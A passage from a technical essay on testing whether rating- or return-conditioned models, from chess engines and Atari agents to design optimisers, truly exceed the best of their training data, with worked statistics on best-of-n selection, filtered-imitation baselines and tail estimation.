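### Chess models with a rating dial

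Chess suits this experiment better than most settings. Players have Elo ratings, which predict results: a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Millions of recorded games include both players' ratings, and an experimenter can measure a model's strength on much the same scale by having it play. The relevant ceiling is the best source's average, which in chess is the rating of the strongest players in the data.

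Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million fast games from the website Lichess. They didn't give it a separate code for each rating. They learned two vectors, one for a weak player rated 500 and one for a strong player rated 3000, and represented a rating k as a mixture of the two:

e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), with γ = (3000 − k)/2500.

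For example, a request for 2500 combines one fifth of the weak vector with four fifths of the strong one. The design is unusually well suited to testing extrapolation because the formula also accepts ratings above 3000. A request for 3500 gives γ = −0.2, which goes past the strong vector by a fifth of the distance between the weak and strong vectors.

Zhang and colleagues had versions of Allie play 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The table gives the strength they measured against players at the two ends of the range.

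| Version of Allie | Requested rating | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples its moves, no search | same as opponent | 1134 | 2136 |
| Plays its most likely move, no search | 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Same amount of search for every move | same as opponent | 1180 | 2318 |
| More search where people think longer | same as opponent | 1196 | 2528 |

The first row is the closest thing to a requested-versus-achieved curve. The request went up by 1,400 points and the measured strength by about 1,000, so the label clearly works. But at a requested rating of 2500, which is inside the training range, the model fell 364 points short, and it scored only 11% against players rated above 2400. The last row nearly closes the gap, but that improvement comes from search, where the program tries out continuations before moving, so it isn't evidence about the label.

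The second row shows that measured strength, on the vertical axis, also depends on the opponents. The request was 2500 throughout, but the measured strength was 1799 against weak opponents and 2260 against strong ones. If the opponents change along with the request, the curve mixes the effects of both. Using a fixed set of opponents at every request would avoid this.

Zhang and colleagues aimed to match human players, and they tested Allie against opponents rated from 1000 to 2600. No request in the table exceeds the strong vector's level of 3000, so the results don't show what Allie would do above it. Because Allie undershoots, a request for 3200 might produce play at 2400, which would improve on its earlier play but still be far below its best sources.

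UniMaia is the one newer model that takes a rating in plain language. Siu and Istead (2026) attached a text encoder to a network from Lc0, an open-source chess engine, and trained only the attachment. They found that the probabilities of individual moves change fairly smoothly as the rating in the prompt rises. They also tested ratings below the training range. Lichess's minimum rating was 600 when people played the training games, and when the requested rating was far below that range, the model drifted back towards *stronger* play. Siu and Istead attribute this to the frozen engine network, which the attachment no longer steers where it has few training examples.

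This is a rare published result on how a rating-conditioned chess model behaves outside its range, and the trend did not continue there. It also shows why any test at the upper end is hard to interpret. The Lc0 family learns from games the engine plays against itself, and it plays far better than the people whose games trained the attachment. If a request for 3500 made UniMaia play above the human range, the strength might come from the engine network, so the result would not show that the model had exceeded its training data. Siu and Istead evaluated the model by how well it predicts human moves, so there is no measured playing strength to plot against the requested rating.

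The chess model in *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) has a flat curve. Badanin trained it on 1.07 billion games between players rated 1800 or more, then taught it to follow written descriptions of style. It follows many of them well. When told to castle queenside and storm the enemy king, it castled queenside in 94% of its games, up from 13%. But general requests about strength had no measurable effect. Without a prompt, the model played at about 1794 on a scale set by a chess engine of adjustable strength, and it stayed within the error margin of that figure when asked to play strongly, like an 800-rated player, or badly on purpose. Only prompts that named specific bad habits made it weaker. A prompt to move instantly and ignore every threat lowered its rating to 1605.

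Badanin attributes the result to the labels, because no description in the training data was paired with weak play. The model learned to use descriptions of style because style varied with them in its examples, whereas strength did not vary with the descriptions. An experimenter who tested only requests for strong play would have seen a plateau and might have concluded that the model had reached a limit, when it had never learned to use the request. Requests for weak play, at the lower end of the curve, distinguish the two cases.

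A third system, Maia-3, also imitates human players. Like Allie, it mixes a weak and a strong vector to set the requested rating, but its scale runs from 0 to 5000, well beyond the ratings it saw in training. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) varied the requested rating from 700 to 2500, which covers most of the training range. To find where in the network the computation takes place, he switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the preference for a given move changed. As the requested rating rose, the heads that mattered lay deeper in the network, by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer for moves that attack king and queen at once, and the shift was in the same direction at all 18 steps.

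Litman did not measure playing strength, and he stayed inside the training range, but his method could still help to interpret a plateau. Extending the sweep above that range would show whether the network's internal workings keep changing as the requested level rises, which we can't tell from the achieved level alone.

Three of these four systems respond to a requested rating, and two of them accept a rating above the training range without modification. None of the four papers includes the experiment that would test extrapolation in chess, which is to request a rating above that of the strongest players in the data and then have the system play fixed opponents.

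### Picking the best request

Experimenters who plot a curve may be tempted to report its highest point. On walker2d, Nguyen and colleagues tried four requests with the unrepaired RvS: 0.8 times the dataset maximum, the maximum, the expert's return and twice the expert's return. The best was 0.8 times the maximum for the medium recordings and the maximum for the other two sets. No request beyond the data's range performed best, which is mildly informative about extrapolation. The results also mean that nobody could have known the right setting without running the robot. Chen and colleagues made a similar choice when they requested half the expert's return from halfcheetah because it worked better than the full amount.

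Choosing the requested level with the best test score can create an apparent peak where none exists. Suppose the essay model averages 8.5 at each of ten requested levels, and each measured average has a standard error of 0.5. The highest of the ten measured averages will be about 9.3 on average. If it happens to fall at 12, asking for more than the maximum will seem to have improved the essays. A second batch of essays at the chosen level, not used to make the choice, would average about 8.5.

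Fresh essays correct the score but don't show how much searching it took to find the best request. Jackson and colleagues propose a way to measure this. They define a method in offline reinforcement learning as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each of its settings, the same for all datasets. They train 20 policies with settings drawn from those ranges, repeatedly take eight of them, and use a selection program to try these out one episode at a time, favouring those that look promising. After each trial they record the true average score of the policy the program currently ranks highest, which gives a graph of performance against the number of trials. The requested level can be treated as another setting, and the graph would then show if it takes 200 trial episodes to find a model's best request.

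The alternative is to fix the request by a rule before testing. Nguyen and colleagues did this by asking every model for the expert's return, and the −0.4 on halfcheetah is RvS's score under that rule. They note that their figures for RvS are lower than those in its original paper, which tuned the request for each task.

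## Compare with the best training example, at equal numbers of tries

The best-of-dataset baseline returns the highest-scoring example in the training data, which requires no learning. It is a serious competitor in tasks where that example can be reused. For instance, an engineer who wants a good superconductor can use the best recipe in the dataset. A chess player can't reuse the best recorded game because the next opponent will make different moves, so in chess the baseline only provides a score to beat.

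A model that loses to this baseline has not exceeded the best of its data. A model that wins may have exceeded it only because it had enough tries. (The top recorded score also tends to fall when someone scores the same example again, because measurement error helped to put it on top.)

### How the best score grows with the number of tries

In the invented dataset (mean quality 50, standard deviation 10), the expected quality of the best text rises with the number of texts, even though the distribution of quality stays the same.

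| Number of texts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 67.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.1 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 75.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 88.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 98.6 |

A maximum therefore can't be compared with an average. Suppose a model's texts average 70, with a standard deviation of 8. That average is 18.5 points below the best training text, so the model seems much worse. But the best of 100 outputs would score about 90, so a researcher could report that text instead and claim that the same model beats the best training text.

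A model can also get a higher best score because its output is more erratic. With 128 tries, each extra point of standard deviation adds about 2.6 points to the expected best score and nothing to the average. A model that averages 60 with a standard deviation of 10 will usually have a higher best score than one that averages 70 with a standard deviation of 5 (about 86 against 83).

### Beating the best training text by selection alone

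Suppose a model has learned to write like the top 1% of everything the 100 writers would ever write, and no better. The 10,000 training texts are a sample of the writers' work, so about 100 of them should come from that top 1%. If the model writes 100 texts, there are two groups of about 100 from the same distribution. Each text is equally likely to be the best of the 200, so the model's best text beats the best training text about half the time. If the model writes 500 texts, it has written 500 of the 600, and its best text wins about 83% of the time.

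For a model that reproduces the top fraction q of the source's work, makes m outputs and faces n training examples, the chance of a win is roughly

m / (m + qn).

The result holds for any distribution of quality in which ties are rare, not only the normal distribution. A plain imitator has q = 1, so the best of its 100 outputs beats the best of 10,000 training examples only 1% of the time, and a win is good evidence against plain imitation. A model that reproduces the top 0.1% of the training data wins the same comparison 91% of the time.

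So a model that beats the best text in a finite dataset has not necessarily extrapolated beyond the distribution that produced the dataset. It has done more than copy, since a model that only repeats training texts can at most match the best of them. The model in the example has learned to write new texts as good as the ones its source writers produce only rarely, but the writers would have produced equally good texts given enough time.

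Repeating the test gives weaker evidence than independent trials would, because every batch is compared with the same training text, which may happen to be weak for the best of 100. Suppose the top-1% model writes eight separate batches of 100 texts, and the best text in every batch beats the best training text. If the model only reproduces the top 1% of its training data, there are nine groups of about 100 top texts, counting the one in the training set, and each is equally likely to have the lowest maximum. The chance of eight wins is therefore about 1 in 9, compared with 1 in 256 for eight independent coin tosses.

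### Fairer comparisons

Both sides should get the same number of tries, but the right number depends on the explanation being tested. If a model only imitates its training data, the best of 10,000 outputs will beat the best of 10,000 training texts half the time, so the comparison is fair. If it instead reproduces the top 1% of the data, the same comparison sets 10,000 good texts against about 100, and the model will win 99% of the time. To test whether a model selects from the top 1%, an experimenter should compare 100 outputs with the 100 best training texts. A model that only selects would still win half the time, so the size of the win matters.

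An experimenter can avoid choosing a single number by plotting the expected best of k tries for many values of k. With the scores sorted from lowest, y(1), to highest, y(n), the average maximum over every possible batch of k is

Σ y(i) × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k),

where i runs from k to n and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The same calculation works for the training texts and for the outputs. A plain imitator's curve lies on top of the dataset's. For the top-1% model, the best of 10 outputs is about as good as the best of 1,000 training texts (82), and the best of 100 outputs is about as good as the best of 10,000. Selection shifts the curve sideways. Past 100 outputs the comparison needs more than 10,000 training texts, and the dataset has no more.

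Upper quantiles vary less from sample to sample than maxima do. If the writers produced a second set of 10,000 texts, its best score would typically differ from the expected 88.5 by about 3 points, while its 99th percentile would differ from the expected 73.3 by about 0.4.

Quantiles also allow a test of the whole distribution. Suppose half of a model's outputs score above 75.8, a level that 0.5% of the writers' texts exceed. If the model is sampling evenly from some top fraction of their work, that fraction must be 1%, and about 0.7% of the outputs should score above 88, because 0.007% of the writers' texts do. If 10% of the outputs score above 88, that is far more than even sampling from the top 1% would produce. A model that gave extra weight to the very best texts could still produce this pattern, so the result is evidence against even sampling but doesn't show that the model exceeds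 its training data.

Any reported gap needs a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the outputs and the training examples. A common method is to resample both sets with replacement, recompute the gap, and repeat several thousand times. This works well for averages and the 99th percentile but fails for the maximum, because a resampled dataset contains the original best example only about 63% of the time and can never contain a better one. If the examples come in groups, such as texts by one writer or games from one training run, whole groups should be resampled, because examples within a group are not independent.

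When the source of the training data still exists, the most convincing check is to collect more data from it. If a million new texts by the same writers include one that scores 98, then those writers could also have written a text that scores 95, as the model did.

### Estimating a tail that the data doesn't reach

When nobody can collect more data, extreme value theory offers an estimate. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to predict rare floods from commoner ones, and Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review its uses in machine learning. Its central result is that, above a high enough threshold u, most familiar distributions have tails of nearly the same form. The form has a scale σ and a shape γ, which is positive for heavy tails, zero for light ones and negative for tails that stop at a finite limit. If a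 share p₀ of the examples lies above u, then the level that a new example exceeds with some smaller probability p is approximately

u + (σ/γ) × [(p₀/p)^γ − 1].

In the invented dataset, 1% of the texts score above 73.3, and they exceed it by 3.4 points on average. The useful score to estimate is the one a writer's text has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding. The top-1% model's best of 100 outputs is about as good as the best of 10,000 texts, so it would exceed that score only about 1% of the time.

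With σ set to match the average excess of 3.4 points, this level is about 105 for a shape of zero, 96 for a shape of −0.1, and 120 for a shape of +0.1. The correct figure for the normal distribution is 97.5. The 100 texts above the threshold determine the shape only to within about 0.1 (one standard error), so a researcher who didn't know that the distribution was normal could not treat an output of 105 as clearly beyond the writers. A lower threshold would make the estimate less variable by including more texts, but the added texts would be more ordinary and resemble the tail less. Engelke and colleagues describe this choice as a trade-off between bias and variance.

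The method also assumes that the examples are independent and come from one unchanging source, which rules out recordings of a program that improved as it played. It needs a smooth tail, so it fails if many examples share the maximum grade or if somebody has removed the highest-graded examples. Engelke and colleagues point out that data carry no information about regions that contain no data, so any statistical guarantee there requires some assumption.

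### Sixteen games against the best recording

Lee and colleagues compared a quality-conditioned Atari model with the best recorded game in its training data. The model played each title 16 times, and they used its three highest-scoring games because they reasoned that a best demonstration should not be compared with the model's average. They plotted the percentage improvement for each title and reported significant improvement in a number of them.

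The recordings had far more tries than the model. The training data held 100 million steps of play for each title, or 50,000 games if a game lasts 2,000 steps on average, while the model played 16. By the formula above, a model that had learned to play like the top 1% of recorded games would beat the best recording with its best game about 3% of the time, or in one or two of the 41 titles. The average of its best three games would beat that recording even less often. Clear wins in many titles would therefore be hard to explain by selection and lucky tries.

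However, the test conditions favoured the model. The program that made the recordings played with sticky actions, a setting in which the game repeats the previous button press a quarter of the time instead of using the new one. Lee and colleagues turned sticky actions off when they tested the model, to reduce the variation between games. A perfect copy of the recorded player would probably also score higher with them off, so the fair comparison is with the recorded player itself, over 16 games without sticky actions. The recordings also store clipped rewards, so the comparison is valid only if the model's games are scored the same way.

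Results also varied widely between games. The table gives ordinary game scores, averaged over the 16 games, for the conditioned model, an otherwise identical model without return labels, and a separate network that learned all the games by playing them.

| Title | With return labels | Without return labels | Learned by playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 14,706 | 5,163 | 2,949 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 | 1,415 |
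| Breakout | 291 | 186 | 33 |
| Amidar | 102 | 101 | 630 |
| Bank Heist | 5 | 63 | 1,070 |
| Video Pinball | 1,008 | 1,141 | 85,351 |

These averages show why anyone claiming to have beaten the data needs to name the game, but they don't replace the comparison with the best recording. In the last three rows, return labels gave no useful gain, and the conditioned model scored far below another network.

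Requesting higher returns than those in the training data can't explain the wins, because the program drew its requests from the returns the model predicted. Lee and colleagues also tried drawing 128 predicted returns and requesting the highest, which worked about equally well.

### The best of 128 designs

*Design-Bench* lists the best training design's score above the scores of the methods it tests. Each method proposes 128 designs per run, and the benchmark averages the highest score from each of eight runs.

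The extra row shows failures that a ranking of methods alone would miss. One simple method trains a network to predict a design's score, then alters the 128 best training designs in 200 small steps to raise the predicted score. In the Ant task, where the design is the body of a four-legged robot, returning the starting designs unaltered would have scored 0.565. After the 200 steps, the best design scored 0.293, because the network had overrated the altered designs.

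*Design-Bench* also tested model inversion networks (MINs), a quality-conditioned method that learns to produce a design from a score. On three of the eight tasks, the averages and standard deviations printed for MINs are identical to those for a version of gradient ascent. This looks like a copying error, so newer results are safer to rely on.

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* compares 25 methods on five of the tasks, again using the best of 128 designs and eight runs. The table shows three quality-conditioned methods. DDOM is a diffusion model that takes the desired score as an input and generates a design by gradually removing noise. UGTL, the paper's own method, learns from sequences of improving designs and is then given a target of 1.3 or 1.5 times the best training score.

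| Task | Best training design | MINs | DDOM | UGTL | Methods above the best training design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (robot body) | 0.565 | 0.906 | 0.908 | 0.958 | 18 of 25 |
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.884 | 0.939 | 0.930 | 0.955 | 17 of 25 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.464 | 0.452 | 0.535 | 22 of 25 |
| TF-Bind-8 (DNA) | 0.439 | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.956 | 25 of 25 |
| TF-Bind-10 (DNA) | 0.467 | 0.633 | 0.616 | 0.674 | 25 of 25 |

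All three beat the best training design on every task, but the margins are small on D'Kitty and, for MINs and DDOM, on Superconductor. The D'Kitty margins are small partly because the best training design already scores 0.884, which leaves little room below 1, the best score in the full dataset. The highest of the 25 scores on that task is 0.971. On Superconductor, three other methods score below the best training design, and two methods beat it by less than one standard deviation of their own results.

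The large margin on TF-Bind-8 is weaker evidence than it looks. The task is to find an eight-letter DNA sequence that binds strongly to a particular protein. The training set contains only the lower-scoring half of the sequences, 32,898 of 65,792. About half of all sequences therefore beat the best training example, and a batch of 128 random guesses would almost certainly include one that does. The equal-tries baseline for this task is the best of 128 random sequences, which is much harder to beat than the best training example's score of 0.439.

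The count of 128 also leaves out designs that are generated but never submitted to the benchmark. UGTL generates 1,000 sequences of 32 new designs each, or 32,000 in total. It uses a network that predicts scores to narrow these to 2,048, sorts them into 128 clusters, and submits the most promising design from each. Some of the gain may come from this filtering and not from the high request. To separate the two, an experimenter could generate 32,000 designs with a lower request, or none, and filter them in the same way. Clustering gave higher scores on all five tasks than submitting the 128 designs with the best predictions, as one would expect if a more varied batch has a better maximum.

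*Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) presents DynAMO, a method that changes the goal of an existing search so that it also rewards a varied batch. DynAMO has no requested level, but the paper's results include a row for the dataset and 95% intervals over ten runs, which show how hard the baseline is to beat. Scores here are on a scale of 100.

| Task | Best training design | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with DynAMO |
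|---|---|---|---|
| TF-Bind-8 | 43.9 | 90.0 ± 4.3 | 90.3 ± 4.7 |
| UTR (gene expression) | 59.4 | 80.9 ± 12.1 | 86.2 ± 0.0 |
| ChEMBL (drug activity) | 60.5 | 60.2 ± 8.9 | 64.4 ± 2.5 |
| Molecule (water repellence) | 88.9 | 88.8 ± 4.0 | 91.2 ± 0.0 |
| Superconductor | 40.0 | 36.0 ± 6.8 | 44.2 ± 7.8 |
| D'Kitty | 88.4 | 65.6 ± 14.5 | 89.8 ± 3.2 |

On four of the six tasks, plain gradient ascent did no better than returning the best training design. With DynAMO, the average score was higher than that baseline on all six tasks, but the interval includes the baseline's score on Superconductor and D'Kitty, and on ChEMBL the interval's lower end is only 1.4 points above the baseline.

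Yao and colleagues report that DynAMO is less competitive on the median of its 128 designs, and they argue that the best design matters more because the practical aim is to find one excellent design. That is reasonable for a chemist who can test all 128, but the median is more informative about whether a model has exceeded its data. If a model's median output beat the best of 10,000 training examples, a model that only reproduced the best part of its source's work would have to be reproducing roughly the top one in 5,000. That is a much stricter requirement than for the best of 100 outputs to beat the same example half the time, which would only require reproducing the top one in 100.

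Results also vary between laboratories. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* reports a rerun of DynAMO with the optimiser Adam, using DynAMO's official code. Scores fell from 84.9 to 78.9 on D'Kitty, from 45.5 to 41.3 on Superconductor, and from 95.2 to 71.9 on TF-Bind-8. The drops on D'Kitty and Superconductor are about as large as the margin by which many methods beat the best training design.

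The largest wins come from tasks with known problems. In the 2026 comparison, CMA-ES, a classical evolutionary search, averaged 1.712 on Ant, far above the best design in the full dataset, but its standard deviation was 0.754. In *Design-Bench*, one method scored 2.056 on Hopper Controller, where the best training example scored 1.0. Yao and colleagues left out both tasks, Ant because other researchers had trouble reproducing its results and Hopper Controller because the original code had errors.

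## Compare with a model trained only on the best examples

If a quality-conditioned model only selects from its data, an ordinary imitator trained on the best of that data should do about as well. This comparison is called filtered imitation. A filtered imitator can face new opponents and answer new prompts, so the baseline also works where the best recorded example can't be reused.

The experimenter sorts the training examples by quality, keeps the top X percent, and trains a network to imitate them without any quality label. The architecture, number of training steps and decoding (the procedure that turns the network's probabilities into an output) should be the same as for the conditioned model. Decoding matters because a network that avoids its less likely actions may play better for that reason alone. Lee and colleagues applied the same cut-off for unlikely actions to their conditioned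 and unlabelled models. They also filtered each Atari game separately. If tasks of different difficulty are filtered together, the top X percent consists mostly of examples from easy tasks.

The experimenter then repeats the training for several values of X. Chen and colleagues introduced this sweep to reinforcement learning as percentile behaviour cloning. At X = 100 the network does plain imitation, and as X approaches zero it copies the single best episode. They point out that finding the best X requires running the trained policies in the environment, so they treat the method as a diagnostic rather than a realistic competitor. If the experimenter tries four values of X for the filtered imitator, they should also try four requested levels for the conditioned model.

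### Purity against quantity

With a smaller X, the network trains on better but fewer examples. To see how these effects combine, suppose that a network trained on n texts from the invented dataset of 10,000 scores 200/√n points below their average quality. This rule is also invented, but real networks do tend to learn less well from fewer examples.

| Share kept | Average quality of the kept texts | Filtered model, 10,000 texts in all | Filtered model, 1,000,000 texts in all |
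|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 48.0 | 49.8 |
| 25% | 62.7 | 58.7 | 62.3 |
| 10% | 67.6 | 61.2 | 66.9 |
| 5% | 70.6 | 61.7 | 69.7 |
| 1% | 76.7 | 56.7 | 74.7 |

With 10,000 texts, training on the top 5% gives the best result in the table. The top 1% contains only 100 texts, and the harm from having so little data outweighs the benefit of its higher quality. With a million texts, the top 1% contains 10,000 texts and gives the best result.

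Now suppose that a conditioned model learns from all 10,000 texts and imitates the top 1%. It scores only 2 points below their average because the ordinary texts also taught it grammar and facts. Its average of 74.7 is at least 13 points higher than that of any filtered model trained on the same dataset. A conditioned model can therefore beat filtered imitation by a wide margin and still be doing upper-tail selection.

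The reverse result is easier to interpret. If filtered imitation matches the conditioned model, then selection is enough to explain the conditioned model's score.

### Decision Transformer on simulated robots

Chen and colleagues used medium and medium-replay recordings to compare Decision Transformer with models trained only on the best X% of the data, for four values of X. Their table includes the reacher, a simulated arm that D4RL doesn't cover.

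| Dataset | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah, medium | 42.6 | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| hopper, medium | 67.6 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 |
| walker2d, medium | 74.0 | 78.8 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| reacher, medium | 51.2 | 51.0 | 48.9 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| halfcheetah, medium-replay | 36.6 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 4.3 |
| hopper, medium-replay | 82.7 | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
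| walker2d, medium-replay | 66.6 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 36.9 |
| reacher, medium-replay | 18.0 | 33.1 | 16.2 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Average, as published | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |

The published averages are 56.1 for conditioning and 56.7 for imitating the top 10%. The eight Decision Transformer scores in the table actually average 54.9, which slightly widens filtering's lead. In six of the eight rows, at least one imitator beats Decision Transformer. Chen and colleagues conclude that their model can focus on a particular subset of the data after training on all of it, which describes upper-tail selection.

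Decision Transformer's largest win over a model trained only on the top 10% of the data is on the hopper medium-replay recordings, where it scored 82.7 (with a standard deviation of 7.0 over three training runs) against 70.6. Later papers do not support this win. Nguyen and colleagues measured 56.4 for Decision Transformer on the same recordings, and Sudhakaran and Risi list 63, both below 70.6.

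On the medium recordings, X makes little difference to most scores, because a single policy produced all the episodes and its best ones resemble the rest. The medium-replay recordings mix early failures with later successes, so filtering helps a lot. For the hopper and the reacher, the score was still rising steeply when X reached 10%, the smallest value in the sweep. A smaller X might have done better, so these scores may understate what selection can achieve. A sweep should therefore continue to smaller values of X until the score falls.

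### Why filtering failed on Atari

On Atari the comparison came out very differently. Scores here run from 0 for random play to 100 for a professional gamer.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 ± 97.5 | 28.5 ± 8.2 | 73.5 ± 6.4 | 108.2 ± 67.5 | 138.9 ± 61.7 |
| Qbert | 15.4 ± 11.4 | 6.6 ± 1.7 | 16.0 ± 13.8 | 11.8 ± 5.8 | 17.3 ± 14.7 |
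| Pong | 106.1 ± 8.1 | 2.5 ± 0.2 | 13.3 ± 2.7 | 72.7 ± 13.3 | 85.2 ± 20.0 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 ± 0.4 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 1.6 ± 0.4 | 2.1 ± 0.3 |

In Breakout, Decision Transformer scored nine times as much as the imitator trained on the top 10%, and it also clearly beat that imitator in Pong. Its lead over plain imitation in Breakout is only about 1.9 standard errors, so the size of that lead is uncertain, but it certainly outscored the top-10% imitator.

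In all four games, the imitator trained on the whole dataset scored highest and the one trained on the top 10% scored lowest. Better examples cannot have made the network play worse, so the filtered baseline was probably weak because it had too few examples. The whole dataset had 500,000 steps, and its top 10% had 50,000, or about 25 games if a game lasts 2,000 steps. A network that has to learn to read the screen from 25 games will play badly, however good those games are.

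Chen and colleagues give the same explanation. They suggest that Decision Transformer uses all the episodes to improve its generalisation, even those whose returns differ from the one requested. That would be an efficient use of scarce data, but it doesn't imply that the model exceeded the best of that data. The returns they requested also fit this explanation. In Breakout and Pong, where conditioning clearly beat plain imitation, they requested roughly the highest return in the dataset. In Qbert and Seaquest, they requested about five times the maximum, and conditioning gained little or nothing over plain imitation.

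They describe the robot datasets as plentiful and the Atari dataset as small, but the medium-replay robot recordings contain roughly 25,000 to 400,000 steps, fewer than the Atari sample. Whether data is scarce depends on how much the network has to learn. The robot networks receive a short list of positions and speeds, while the Atari networks receive images.

A puzzle called Key-to-Door supports this reading. The agent must pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room, and reach a door in a third, and it is rewarded only if it has the key. The training data are random walks, which succeed about 3% of the time. With 1,000 walks, of which about 31 should be successful, Decision Transformer solved the task in 71.8% of attempts, and an imitator trained only on the successful walks solved it in 69.9%. With 10,000 walks, the figures were 94.6% and 95.1%. When a task is simple enough to learn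 from a few dozen good examples, training only on those examples works about as well as conditioning on quality.

### A control for data use

To find out what caused a gap like the one in Breakout, an experimenter can add models that differ from filtered imitation in one respect at a time.

| Model | Training data | Label during training | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered imitator | top 10% | none | none |
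| Tagged model | everything | "top 10%" or "rest" | "top 10%" |
| Scored model, ordinary request | everything | exact score | best score in the data |
| Scored model, high request | everything | exact score | above the best score |

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the tagged model and the filtered imitator would both learn what the source does when its output is in the top 10%. If the tagged model does better in practice, the poor examples must have helped it learn that behaviour, and the gap measures how much they helped.

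If using exact scores and requesting the best recorded score brings a further gain, that gain comes from finer selection, because the best score picks out a narrower group than the top 10%. Only a gain from requesting a score above the best recorded one might be extrapolation, and it still has to pass the earlier tests, such as exceeding the best example in a fair comparison.

Suppose the filtered imitator's essays average 7.4, the tagged model's 8.3, and the scored model's 8.5, whether the scored model is asked for a 10 or a 12. Conditioning then beats filtering by 1.1 grades. Of that gain, 0.9 comes from learning from poor essays as well as good ones, 0.2 from finer selection, and none from asking for a higher grade than the data contained.

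If the source can supply more data, another test is to give the imitator more good examples. Anyone repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment could collect ten times as many recorded steps, keep the top 10%, and train the imitator on those 500,000 steps, as many as Decision Transformer had in total. If the imitator then reached 267 in Breakout, a shortage of good examples would explain the original gap. A gap caused by such a shortage should shrink as the dataset grows, while one caused by extrapolation should remain.

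An option that takes fewer resources is to train the imitator on everything first and then only on the top 10%, with the same total number of training steps. The imitator can then use poor games to learn what the screen means and good games to learn how to play. If it catches up with the quality-conditioned model, the difference in data use explains the gap. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because the imitator may forget some of what it learned in the first stage during the second.

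### Forty-one games and ten million good steps each

Lee and colleagues ran part of this control on their multi-game Atari data. They kept the top 10% of episodes from each game and trained three 40-million-parameter networks: an imitator on the top 10%, a return-conditioned model on the same episodes, and a return-conditioned model on all the data. Imitation worked better with the filtered data than with all of it, while the return-conditioned model did better with all the data and also beat the imitator trained on the top 10%. They report only this ranking, not exact scores, and it was the same whether they combined games by the interquartile mean or the median.

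Filtering helped imitation in Lee and colleagues' experiment but hurt it in Chen and colleagues', although both groups used recordings from the same kind of learning program. The amount of data probably explains the difference. The top 10% of Lee and colleagues' data contains about 10 million steps per game, roughly 200 times as many as Chen and colleagues' top 10%.

Both conditioned models had return labels, but only one was trained on the poorer episodes, so its better performance came from the additional data. Lee and colleagues had expected this because they thought weak play was more varied and could teach a network about the game and the consequences of bad decisions. Their design has no tagged model, so it doesn't show how much of the conditioned model's lead over the filtered imitator came from the labels and how much came from the extra data. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer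 for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses a similar design, training an imitator and a Decision Transformer on the same high-return episodes, though with different architectures.

The winning model was a conditioned network, and conditioned networks of its size scored below the typical level of their training data. The filtered imitator scored lower still, even though it had trained on the best tenth of those recordings. Because it played much worse than the examples it was imitating, beating it is weak evidence that a model exceeded its data. Papers should therefore report the average quality of the filtered examples next to the score of the model trained on them.

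### When poor examples save data

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared the two methods mathematically. Filtered imitation learns only from the top fraction of episodes in the dataset, while a conditioned model learns from all of them. In their error bounds, the term due to finite data is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of episodes used. Keeping only the top 10% therefore makes this term 1.8 times as large, and keeping only the top 1% makes it 3.2 times as large.

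The problem is far worse in some tasks. In the earlier 20-step task with a good and a poor route, high-scoring episodes are so rare that an imitator would need a tiny ρ to match the best possible policy, which would leave almost no training data.

Conditioning doesn't necessarily need fewer examples. Its upper limit on error is divided by the coverage of the requested return, so 1% coverage multiplies the limit by 100. The limit for filtered imitation has no such factor in a deterministic task. Because these are only upper limits, they can't be used to predict which method will perform better. The conditioned network must also learn how to behave at every level of return, which may take a larger network.

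Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that conditioning should do better than training only on the best episodes when low-return episodes still contain useful information about how to interact with the environment. In Breakout, for instance, a player who loses early still moves the paddle towards the ball many times. In Key-to-Door, a random walk that misses the key contains much less information about how to find it.

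One of their datasets has only 25 human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen. The conditioned models beat the imitators, including the filtered one, on this dataset. They tried training the filtered baseline on the top 2% and the top 10% of the data, but 10% of 25 demonstrations is only two or three. As on Atari, the filtered baseline had too little data to show what selection could achieve.

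### The most that perfect selection can gain

The experiments so far compare imperfect networks, but a theorem in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the gain from selection when learning is perfect. The paper studies a policy that copies the actions its source took in episodes that ended in success. If "success" means landing in the top X percent, filtered imitation would learn this policy from unlimited data.

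Consider one state. The source chooses action a with probability b(a), and an episode that continues from there succeeds with probability q(a). Let v be the average of q(a) over the source's choices, which is its overall chance of success from that state. By the Bayes formula, the new policy chooses a with probability b(a)q(a)/v. If it chooses one action this way and the source then takes over again, the chance of success is the sum of b(a)q(a)²/v over all actions. The relative gain is therefore

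Σ b(a) q(a)²/v² − 1 = (variance of q)/v².

Russo calls the right-hand side the action-influence. It is large when the choice of action strongly affects the chance of success, and zero when all the source's actions are equally good.

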